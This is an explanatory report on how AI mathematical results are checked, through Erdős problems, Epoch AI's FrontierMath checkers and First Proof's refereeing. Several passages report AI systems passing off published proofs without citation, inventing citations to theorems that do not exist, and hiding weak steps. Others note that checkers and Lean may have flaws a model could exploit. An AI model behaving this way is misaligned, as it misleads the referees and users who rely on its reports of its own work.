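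In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page for Problem 339, and the model replied with a reference to a published solution. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced this accurately on October 12. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that he praised the model's literature search and wrote that it had "solved" the problem by realising that someone had solved it 20 years before. Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open".

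Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", because the model had only found papers he had missed. OpenAI's staff deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder.

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke describe telling GPT-5 to search online for a published solution to each open problem. The references it gave were generally accurate. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) blames the model for its promoters' mistake by writing that it had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own.

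Some of these solutions were hard to find. The solution to Problem 1043 was a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settled Problem 515 proved a more general result in different vocabulary and did not mention Erdős.

### Contamination through a wrong label

The ten Erdős problems were contaminated in an unusual way, because their answers were already public when the problems were wrongly listed as open. A model could look the answers up, as GPT-5 did, or could already have learned them in training.

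*OEIS Open* (2026) introduces a benchmark of unproved conjectures about integer sequences. It relies on the same argument as HorizonMath, that an unsolved problem has no solution to leak. But an evaluator can only choose problems that somebody has labelled open, and some of those may already have been solved.

A model may also reproduce a published solution without citing it. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, the model gave an elegant proof that a certain quantity must be at least half the number of points in a network, and the two then showed that this bound was exact. They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session whether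 it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. Asking for sources in a separate session takes little effort, but they thought of this check only after learning about the paper.

### Seven hundred problems and four new solutions

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test from December 2 to 9, 2025. Feng and colleagues gave the 700 problems then listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. The agent includes a verifier that rejects proposed answers it finds faulty. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed down the remaining answers, and specialists then examined 27 candidates closely.

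| Stage | Number | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers that passed the agent's own verifier | 212 | |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the question as intended | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 2% |

The true-positive rate is therefore 31.5%, 6.5% or 2%, depending on what counts as a true positive. All three rates cover only answers that passed the verifier. Nobody reports grading the other 488, so the verifier may have discarded correct solutions. Nor is 13 out of 700 a success rate because, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, the 13 include solutions that the agent merely located, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

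Even the verdicts on correctness involved some judgment. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to Problem 1051, which asks whether the sum of a certain infinite series is irrational. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one step, which the model had justified by citing "standard comparison theorems", was not rigorous enough. They debated it but could not agree, so the team published the proof from another run.

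Of the nine correct solutions that were not new, Aletheia took five from the literature. It worked out the other four itself, and people then found that the results were already known. One of these was the answer to Problem 397, the olympiad question mentioned earlier. The problem concerns the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*, which is 6 for *m* = 2 and 20 for *m* = 3. It asks whether there are only finitely many ways to multiply different numbers of this kind and get the same product. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many. In its first case, the numbers for *m* = 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for *m* = 2, 6 and 49. This is easy to check:

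- The numbers for 3 and 4 are 20 and 70, with product 1,400.
- The numbers for 2 and 6 are 6 and 924, with product 5,544.
- The number for 50 is 3.96 times the number for 49, and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544.

Checking the general formula takes only a few lines of algebra, but finding out that it was old took much longer. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, found the same solution after Aletheia did, and people noticed the 2012 selection test only after that. A commenter on an olympiad forum had called the question "too easy".

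Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the work privately to outside experts, and again after publication. Each time, it fell because earlier work was found, not because a proof contained an error. The first public version of the paper listed five new solutions, and *From Solvers to Research*, which covers work up to October 2026, still gives that figure.

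The four remaining results are modest. Two answer only part of a problem, and a third follows immediately from published results. The team thought none would make a research paper on its own, though the proof for Problem 1051 later grew into one.

### Correct proofs of the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers did not address the question Erdős meant to ask. If a problem's statement is missing a condition, or uses a term with two accepted meanings, a proof can be flawless without solving the intended problem. The unintended version is often trivial.

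Problem 654 asks whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample by placing half the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical one, in mirror-image pairs. The symmetry makes many distances equal, so every point has fewer than three quarters of *n* different distances to the others. This fully answers the question on Bloom's website, but in earlier papers Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out the construction. Aletheia tried that version too and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues count the solution as partial and include it among their four new ones.

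Erdős himself caused some of the errors. Bloom's website accurately copied Problem 75 from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it, although he had stated it correctly elsewhere. In a stronger version of the problem, the missing condition limits the size of an infinite network. Without it, a network too large for the intended question still counts as an answer. Aletheia's solution was correct and not trivial, and the team learned of the mistake only by consulting outside experts.

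Most of the 50 misreadings occurred because the team had not given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's website uses for certain technical terms, so the agent often chose another valid meaning. The 6.5% therefore partly reflects how the team set up the test, and an agent with the definitions might have done better.

A formal proof does not remove this difficulty. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, verifies each step of a proof written in it, but someone who knows the subject has to check whether the formal statement matches what Erdős intended.

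### Tao's public list

After the October episode, claims about Erdős problems came quickly. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already found that paper, and Feng's team supplied the correction. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

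On January 4, 2026, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called it a milestone, with caveats. He wrote that the result was not in the existing literature "to the best of our knowledge", that others had proved similar results by similar methods, and that the website's users had reconstructed the question.

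Tao also started a public wiki page to record such contributions. It separates work that AI did largely alone from work in which people played a significant part, and notes whether anyone has found comparable earlier literature. Its latest data are from June 30, 2026, and it is no longer updated. *From Solvers to Research* gives counts for its categories, of which these are the largest:

| Category | Problems |
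|---|---|
| AI largely alone, no comparable literature found | 57 |
| AI largely alone, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |
| AI largely alone, building on literature already known | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
| AI search for earlier literature | 77 |
| Formal version of a proof or result | 184 |

The first two rows cover 81 problems for which nobody knew of comparable work when the AI produced its answer. If no problem appears in both rows, searchers later found such work for 30% of them. The 57 is a provisional count of new results because more problems may move from the first row to the second. Some entries are also partial, incorrect or unverified, and the page does not record how many problems people tried without success, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

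Tao warns on the page against being impressed by a problem's age. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, he reasons that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by several orders of magnitude, and that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature.

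### How much a failed search proves

A novelty check can never prove that a result is new, but a failed literature search is still evidence that it is. Bloom, Tao and others began posting reports of failed searches on the website, and Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the solution is probably not in the published literature.

The strength of this evidence depends on the search's recall, which here means the share of existing solutions it would find. Suppose that before the search there is a probability *k* that a published solution exists, and that the search has recall *r*. If it finds nothing, the probability that a solution exists falls to

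*k*(1 − *r*) / (*k*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *k*).

The Erdős problems give a rough idea of both numbers. GPT-5's October search covered every problem then listed as open and found ten solutions. Two months later, Aletheia found published solutions to Problems 333, 591, 705 and 992. Judging by their problem numbers, these four were probably already on the list in October. If so, GPT-5 found at most ten of 14, a recall of 71% or less. Four of the eight solutions that Aletheia worked out itself were already known, so *k* might be about one half.

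With *k* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.7, one failed search lowers the probability of an earlier solution from 50% to 23%. A second, independent search with the same recall would lower it to 8%. In practice, searches are rarely independent, because all of them are likely to miss a paper that uses unusual vocabulary. Some solutions were also never published. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people had already discovered every AI solution that still appears new, but considered the results too unimportant to publish.

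Problems that AI solves are also more likely than open problems in general to have an earlier solution, because the easiest problems are both the most likely to be solved by a model and the most likely to have been solved by a mathematician in passing. The answer to Problem 1089, for example, appeared in a remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never mentioned this paper in its reasoning but repeatedly cited the paper's sequel, so Feng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the answer in training.

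Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing problems that many specialists have studied, since an overlooked solution is then less likely. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting, all open as of August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In the first benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra solved two with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68.

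Epoch AI says that no model trained before August 2026 can have learned a solution. This still depends on the problems being correctly labelled "open", but that label is far more trustworthy for these problems than for the obscure ones. The agents have no internet access, but they can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so they could find a forgotten solution there. Epoch AI has published transcripts of some successful attempts, which readers can check for signs of this.

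## FrontierMath: Open Problems and its checking programs

For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI asks working mathematicians to propose unsolved problems and to write a program for each that can check a solution. Epoch AI calls these programs verifiers. Writing them does part of the checking work in advance, whereas mathematicians usually start checking an answer to an Erdős problem only after a model has produced it. The collection opened in January 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July.

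One purpose of FrontierMath: Open Problems, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), is to give AI's mathematical results a "denominator". Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom the ones the models fail on. Publishing a list in advance at least lets everyone see which problems remain unsolved.

Most mathematical results are proofs in ordinary language, which no simple program can check. Epoch AI therefore accepts only problems whose solution a program can test. The solution may be a concrete object, such as a polynomial with a certain property, or an algorithm that constructs an object for every whole number *n*. The checker runs such an algorithm on values of *n* for which nobody knows a construction. In its call for problems, Epoch AI asks that the check take less than an hour on a typical laptop and that at least two professional mathematicians have already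 attempted the problem.

### A problem about overlapping groups

Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte contributed a problem about hypergraphs, which are collections of overlapping groups. The groups can be thought of as clubs, with every person belonging to at least one. The aim is to have as many people as possible while ensuring that, for any selection of clubs, no more than a set number of people, *n*, belong to exactly one of the selected clubs.

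The example in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* has eight people and four clubs:

- Club A: 1, 3, 4, 5
- Club B: 2, 3, 4, 5
- Club C: 4, 5, 6, 7
- Club D: 4, 5, 6, 8

Club A alone gives a count of four. A and B together give two, because only people 1 and 2 belong to exactly one of them. All four clubs together give four (people 1, 2, 7 and 8). None of the 15 ways to pick clubs gives a count above four. Eight is also the largest number of people possible with a limit of four.

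The largest number soon becomes hard to find as the limit grows. For a limit of seven, an undergraduate, Lauren Ostrea, established in 2022 that it is 17, using a program that ran overnight to rule out 18. A person can still check her arrangement of 17 by hand. For a limit of 20, mathematicians had found an arrangement of 64 people and proved that more than 71 was impossible. Epoch AI asked for an arrangement of 66 people with at most 20 clubs. A laptop can check an answer by trying every selection of one or more clubs, of which there are at most 1,048,575.

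Trying every possible arrangement would take far too long. For a limit of only 15 and a target of 45 people, Brian estimated that there were more than 10¹⁶³ arrangements, even on optimistic assumptions. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ per second would need about 10¹³⁸ years. Anyone who finds a solution therefore almost certainly has an idea about how to construct one.

The full problem asks for such an idea in general form. Brian and Paul Larson had already shown how to build an arrangement of *k*ₙ people for every limit *n*, where *k*₁ = 1 and

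*k*ₙ = ⌊*n*/2⌋ + *k*_⌊*n*/2⌋ + *k*_⌊(*n*+1)/2⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For large *n*, *k*ₙ grows like ½*n* log₂ *n*, while the proved upper limit grows like *n* ln *n*, so the known arrangements reached about 72% of the upper limit. A solver had to submit a short program that takes *n* and outputs an arrangement larger than *k*ₙ by some constant factor, starting no later than *n* = 15. A checker can test the program only for some values of *n*, so a pass is strong evidence of a general method but not a proof.

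### Levels of significance

For the July expansion, an editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed the proposals: Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four levels:

| Level | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on the problem, and someone posed it at least ten years ago. It has links to broader questions but is no large research programme's priority. |
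| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work solved problems like this. |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would probably take the time to understand the outline. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be one of the year's best results. |

When several levels seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose cautiously to avoid downgrading a problem after someone solved it. The ratings are still a matter of taste. Litt writes in the board's commentary that he does not care for some of the problems but defers to the specialists.

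Ratings given in advance also can't account for how a model will reach a solution. In January, Epoch AI listed circumstances that would make a solution less impressive. For example, a company might spend a month of supercomputer time on a search that nobody had run at that scale, and solve the problem with less mathematical insight than its proposer expected. Bloom, too, wants readers to study the methods and the experts' comments as well as the count of solved problems.

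### What acceptance by a checker establishes

When the checking program accepts a solution, Epoch AI notes the result on the problem's page but doesn't add it to the headline count until a mathematician confirms it.

This second step matters most where the checker accepts numerical evidence. Suppose the problem is to find a fast method of factoring large whole numbers. A checker can run the method on numbers that no known method could factor in the time allowed. Success would be a strong sign of a mathematical advance but would not prove that the method works on all numbers. Epoch AI accepts such checkers because they let it include many more problems. It tries to design the tests so that any accepted answer is almost certain to be interesting in some way.

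Before anyone has solved a problem, Epoch AI tests its checker on variants with known solutions. The hypergraph problem has a warm-up version that asks for 64 people instead of 66, and a working checker must accept the known arrangement. The warm-ups also show whether a model understands the instructions. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups but made little progress on the open versions, and sometimes gave up after recognising that a problem was open.

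Testing a checker on a known solution to an easier variant doesn't show how it will handle an unforeseen kind of solution. On July 31, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with an unusually large number of singular points. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by switching a single crossing. This second problem had been the pilot's showcase example of a breakthrough problem.

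A checker can also be too lenient. Epoch AI quotes Litt's warning that some checkers may test something weaker than the problem requires, or have a flaw that a model can exploit. He concludes that "human review will still be essential".

Epoch AI could have avoided writing a separate checker for each problem by asking for formal proofs in Lean. It gave three reasons for not doing so: some problems are hard to state in Lean, a model might find the right mathematics but fail to formalise it, and Lean may contain obscure bugs that a model could exploit. Bloom adds that in many areas, formalising an argument is much harder than finding a path that seems to work.

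By September, Epoch AI had nevertheless built FrontierMath Erdős on Lean. In the paper introducing it, Epoch AI and Bloom acknowledge that the earlier design's checkers are laborious to write and prone to error, that a checker's acceptance of an answer does not prove it correct, and that the format excludes the vast majority of open problems.

### The hypergraph solution

In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had solved Erdős Problem 728 with an earlier model, got a solution to the full hypergraph problem from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the problem as a conjecture that Brian and Larson made in 2019 and had tried several times to prove without success. Brian had estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried the problem and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it.

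Brian confirmed the solution. He had wondered whether the model's approach might be possible, but it had seemed hard to work out. The new construction removes an inefficiency in the one he and Larson had made, and he planned to write it up for publication.

A reader who commented on the announcement compared the result to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. On this view, Barreto and Price had kept prompting until the model produced what they wanted. Epoch AI's later tests are good evidence against this. After the first solution, Epoch AI finished building a standard test setup and ran six other models on the problem, four times each:

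| Model | Successful runs out of four |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

Models from three companies could solve the problem without Barreto and Price's help. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it first partly because two skilled users happened to try it, so being first is weak evidence that it was the best of these models. The table also suggests that models had only recently become able to solve the problem. If all six models had been equally able, the chance that all five successes came from the first three would have been only about 2%. But four failures by a single model are weak evidence that it can't solve the problem, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its runs will fail four times in a row 32% of the time.

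The five successful runs also established less than the original solution did. Epoch AI did not test whether the models behind them could also prove, in a complete write-up, that their constructions work in general.

Epoch AI now tests leading models around their release. As of July, each model gets four runs per problem and may write up to one million tokens (roughly, word fragments) per run. It can run Python and other programs and search the web, so it could look up a published solution.

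On July 31, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it did not meet the minimum bar for notability. Epoch AI did not say which condition the problem failed, but the conjecture dates from 2019, and the lowest level requires ten years. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution because it judged that no solution would be publishable on its own.

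These corrections make the ratings less firm than intended. A problem often looks easier once someone has solved it, and if Epoch AI scrutinises solved problems more than unsolved ones, its count will understate what AI has done.

### Why there are no percentage scores

Epoch AI retires each problem once a person or a model solves it, so two models released six months apart may face different sets of problems. If the problem was to beat a record, the first improvement counts as the solution, and any further target is unofficial. Epoch AI prefers statements such as "AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but no major advances" to percentages for individual systems.

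A percentage score would be hard to interpret, because some of the problems probably can't be solved as stated. Epoch AI roughly guesses that this is true of 10% to 40% of them, or five to 20 of the 50. The object to be found may not exist, or it may be too large for the checker. In September, for example, Epoch AI withdrew a problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. If someone proves that the object doesn't exist, the checker can't verify the proof, so Epoch AI waits for mathematicians to accept it.

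A model's failure on one problem is therefore weak evidence of a limit to its ability, but failure on every problem at a level is stronger evidence. Even if 40% of the problems at a level were unsolvable, the chance that ten chosen independently were all unsolvable would be about one in 10,000.

The checkers also restrict what mathematics the benchmark covers. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A program could check a counterexample of reasonable size, but a proof would not provide such an object to test. Epoch AI leaves this problem out because mathematicians generally believe that no counterexample exists. The benchmark favours constructions and counterexamples, and leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at these problems, in which case its progress here would be weak evidence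 of progress in the rest of mathematics.

The public record of attempts, which is needed to calculate a model's success rate, is also incomplete. Since June 27, Epoch AI has not shown failed AI attempts on its website, so the public can see which problems remain unsolved, but not how often each model has tried them.

### The tally and the question of credit

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on July 31 that AI had solved three of the problems. Epoch AI has since changed the status of several others, mainly because people and models had worked on them together.

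One of the solutions from July was an explicit description of the 2-adic absolute Galois group, an object from number theory. David Turturean found it, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro. The newsletter *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026) reports that the checker accepted the description first, and that Epoch AI marked the problem solved only after Turturean and David Roe produced a full proof.

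In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on X a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which he had found with two other people and Claude. This is a square grid of plus and minus signs, 668 on each side, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Since 2005, 668 had been the smallest size without a known example. To check the matrix, a program only has to compare its 222,778 pairs of rows. Alpöge also announced matrices for every other missing size up to 2,000. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, writes that this "one-tweet mathematics" annoyed some colleagues, though he liked it.

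The matrix is enough to show that the solution is correct, but not who had the ideas. To decide who gets credit, Epoch AI relies heavily on what the people involved report. On August 12 it provisionally credited the matrix to AI and promised to revise this if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a stake in who gets the credit.

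A day earlier, Epoch AI had credited people with solving a harder problem. The problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetries of a structure called the Mathieu group M₂₃, and it was rated a major advance in the pilot. Huang and colleagues solved it with AI, but one of them said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. At the time, Epoch AI counted a solution as AI's only if the core ideas were unambiguously the model's.

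This rule stopped working as more such cases arrived. On September 16, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously, and applied it to several solved problems. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions if an analysis allows only two categories. The same evidence can therefore give a lower count if the question is what models can do alone than if it is what people can do with them.

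### Paying for the checkers

Epoch AI asks each contributor for an account of the problem's history and significance, the exact prompt for the models, answers to a survey, and the checker with its documentation and test cases. It pays more for problems that take more work, usually because the checker is more complex. Epoch AI describes payments to mathematicians as its main cost. It has a grant from Schmidt Sciences and sells access to the checkers.

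Epoch AI developed Open Problems independently and is its sole owner, though OpenAI had funded the original FrontierMath. Any buyer can get access on the same terms, but OpenAI was still the only buyer in September 2026.

Unlike an ordinary benchmark's answer key, these checkers reveal no solutions, because nobody has any. But access to them still gives OpenAI an advantage, because it can test as many candidate solutions as it likes, while people without access have to email each one to Epoch AI and wait for the result. Running a checker repeatedly also makes it easier to find weaknesses in it, by accident or on purpose, which is another reason to have a mathematician examine accepted answers.

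Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor about any success, and may publish the solution jointly with them. The published terms do not mention a duty to report failures, so OpenAI could try every problem thousands of times and the public would learn only of the solutions.

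## First Proof and expert grading of AI proofs

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, asks AI systems for proofs in ordinary language, which Epoch AI's checking programs can't evaluate. It has held three rounds of ten questions each, in February, June and October 2026, and has had specialists grade the proofs since June.

### Questions that someone has already answered

The questions come from mathematicians' current research. Contributors submit results they have proved but not yet published, often small steps towards a larger theorem. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that this removes much of the contamination problem, because the answers have never appeared online or in a talk. A model's proof is still a discovered item. It can be correct and differ from the contributor's proof, so an expert has to read it rather than just compare the two.

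First Proof's contributors normally know the answer to their question and have a proof of a few pages. A failure is therefore better evidence of a model's limits than a failure on one of Epoch AI's open problems, which may have no solution. Knowing the answer also lets referees reject some attempts quickly. For two of the June questions, for example, one system tried to prove a statement the contributors knew to be false. However, the test can't show whether a model can prove something that no person has proved.

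### The February round

The organisers published the first ten questions in early February with encrypted answers, and gave everyone about a week to try them. They had tested two public models, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and each contributor assessed the best answer to their own question. Only the answers to Questions 9 and 10 were correct. For Question 5, the models produced essentially the right theorem but sketched or garbled parts of the proof. For Question 6, ChatGPT reported having no answer, while Gemini produced a purported proof that was very vague about how to finish the argument.

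The model's answer to Question 10 was better than that of Tamara Kolda, who had set the question, because it needed less computation. Kolda then searched for the answer's main idea and found it in an existing paper that the model had not cited. For Question 1, a very short sketch of the proof had already been public on the contributor's homepage for some time, and ChatGPT cited it as if it were a detailed proof.

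OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model and published its attempts on February 14. The company initially thought its proof for Problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. By February 20, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five proofs (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) as having a high chance of being correct and several others as still under review.

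These five can't be compared directly with the two that the organisers obtained from public models. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, objects that this help broke the project's rules. The organisers did not enforce any rules in that round, and OpenAI acknowledged that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

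Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. This figure is based on informal discussion on a message board, because the organisers had no funding or formal grading. They found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", and in some cases it was hard to tell how much of the work people had done.

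### Stricter rules in June

For the second round, the organisers founded a nonprofit, recruited 30 referees and ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that a system could use only publicly available models and had 24 hours to answer all ten questions without human help. These rules excluded Google's Aletheia, as 王 (2026) notes in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese digest of Nature's coverage.

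OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three university teams entered harnesses, programs that call a model many times, for instance to check and revise its drafts. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The organisers also screened the questions with AI models. They dropped two questions after a model reduced one to a published result and found a reference that quickly led to an answer to the other. The models had 30 minutes per question and solved none of the final ten. The set is therefore probably harder for AI than a random sample of such research questions.

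The referees met at Harvard for two days. Each solution carried an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that they couldn't tell which system had written it. Two or three referees read each one and chose among four grades, and the editors then settled on a single verdict. The top two grades counted as a pass:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost of the run |
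|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The true-positive rate was 44% (17 of 39 solutions), although several of the rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete.

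Technical faults affected two systems' scores. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and the organisers find it plausible that it would otherwise have passed. Momus's developers reported that timeouts had corrupted its run. On the other nine problems, ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT and passed two that ChatGPT failed, so its harness seems to have helped. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone but passed the same number of problems.

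If all 30 referees worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. Each referee received "modest research funding", according to Abouzaid and colleagues, but their report includes neither the amount nor the hours. AI companies, including OpenAI, donated part of the money, which is one reason it matters that the solutions were anonymous. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". According to the article, reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

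### What a pass meant

The organisers told the referees to give any comprehensible and correct proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it and would not need to check the result. A pass therefore meant that a proof was correct or easy to repair, but not that a journal would publish it. UCLA's answer to Problem 7 passed even though its referees agreed that it was not up to publication standards.

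Problem 2 shows how much published work can help a model with a proof that is absent from its training data. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently published a proof of how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he changed the question so that his published results no longer applied directly. He expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to be able to solve the new version fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years.

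Three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line, including the labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*, without citing it. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that UCLA's solution cited other papers on the subject but not his. All three systems still passed because of the grading rule.

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 is much better evidence of originality. The problem is to determine whether a randomly fluctuating curve, governed by a given equation, can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. The contributors took four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved this in a different way and obtained a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

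Problem 3 was partly an open problem. It concerns a set of weights that add up to 1, each counted independently with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the total is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are. The value 0.4 fails, because with three weights of one third, the total reaches 0.4 only when at least two are counted, which happens 35.2% of the time rather than the required 40%.

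The contributors suspected that the inequality holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but had proved it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They thought that proving it for the whole range might be as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved it when *p* is 1/*k*, and when *p* is 2/*k* with *k* at least 6. The referees considered the 2/*k* result new and passed the solution, although neither ProofCouncil nor the contributors had fully answered the question.

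The time people needed was a poor guide to what the systems could solve. Problem 6 took its two contributors four to five months of serious effort, but the two systems that submitted essentially flawless proofs did so within a day. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time over two weeks on Problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. Williams, whom 王 quotes, thinks the unsolved problems may just be further from the published literature, rather than harder. That would fit Problem 2, though ten problems are too few to establish it.

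### How far the referees disagreed

In the disagreements the editors describe, the referees chose neighbouring grades but agreed on whether the solution passed. For example, one referee rated ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions to the wording.

The referees of ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a "fact" wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how someone might prove it. The choice between the two grades depended on how easy the gap would be to fill, which they couldn't tell.

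Other decisions may have been closer, since Scientific American reports that some answers fell on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold" and gives ChatGPT's score as four to five. The referees met in one place and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement between people working separately.

### Why the proofs are hard to referee

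Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest one. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 was generally lucid, but it covered easy material at length and the crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph relied on insufficient standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim. A referee who judged such a proof by its general care would be misled.

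A false citation can replace the hard part of a proof. For Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, which made the rest of the proof trivial. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. For Problem 3, both ChatGPT and UCLA's system cited papers for two key steps, but the referees could not find those steps in the papers. A slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's steps would have settled a form of another open conjecture. Referees therefore have to look up the cited papers as well as follow the argument.

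A one-word error can invalidate a proof. In its answer to Problem 5, ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but the theorem holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that it allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the central difficulty. The editors note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

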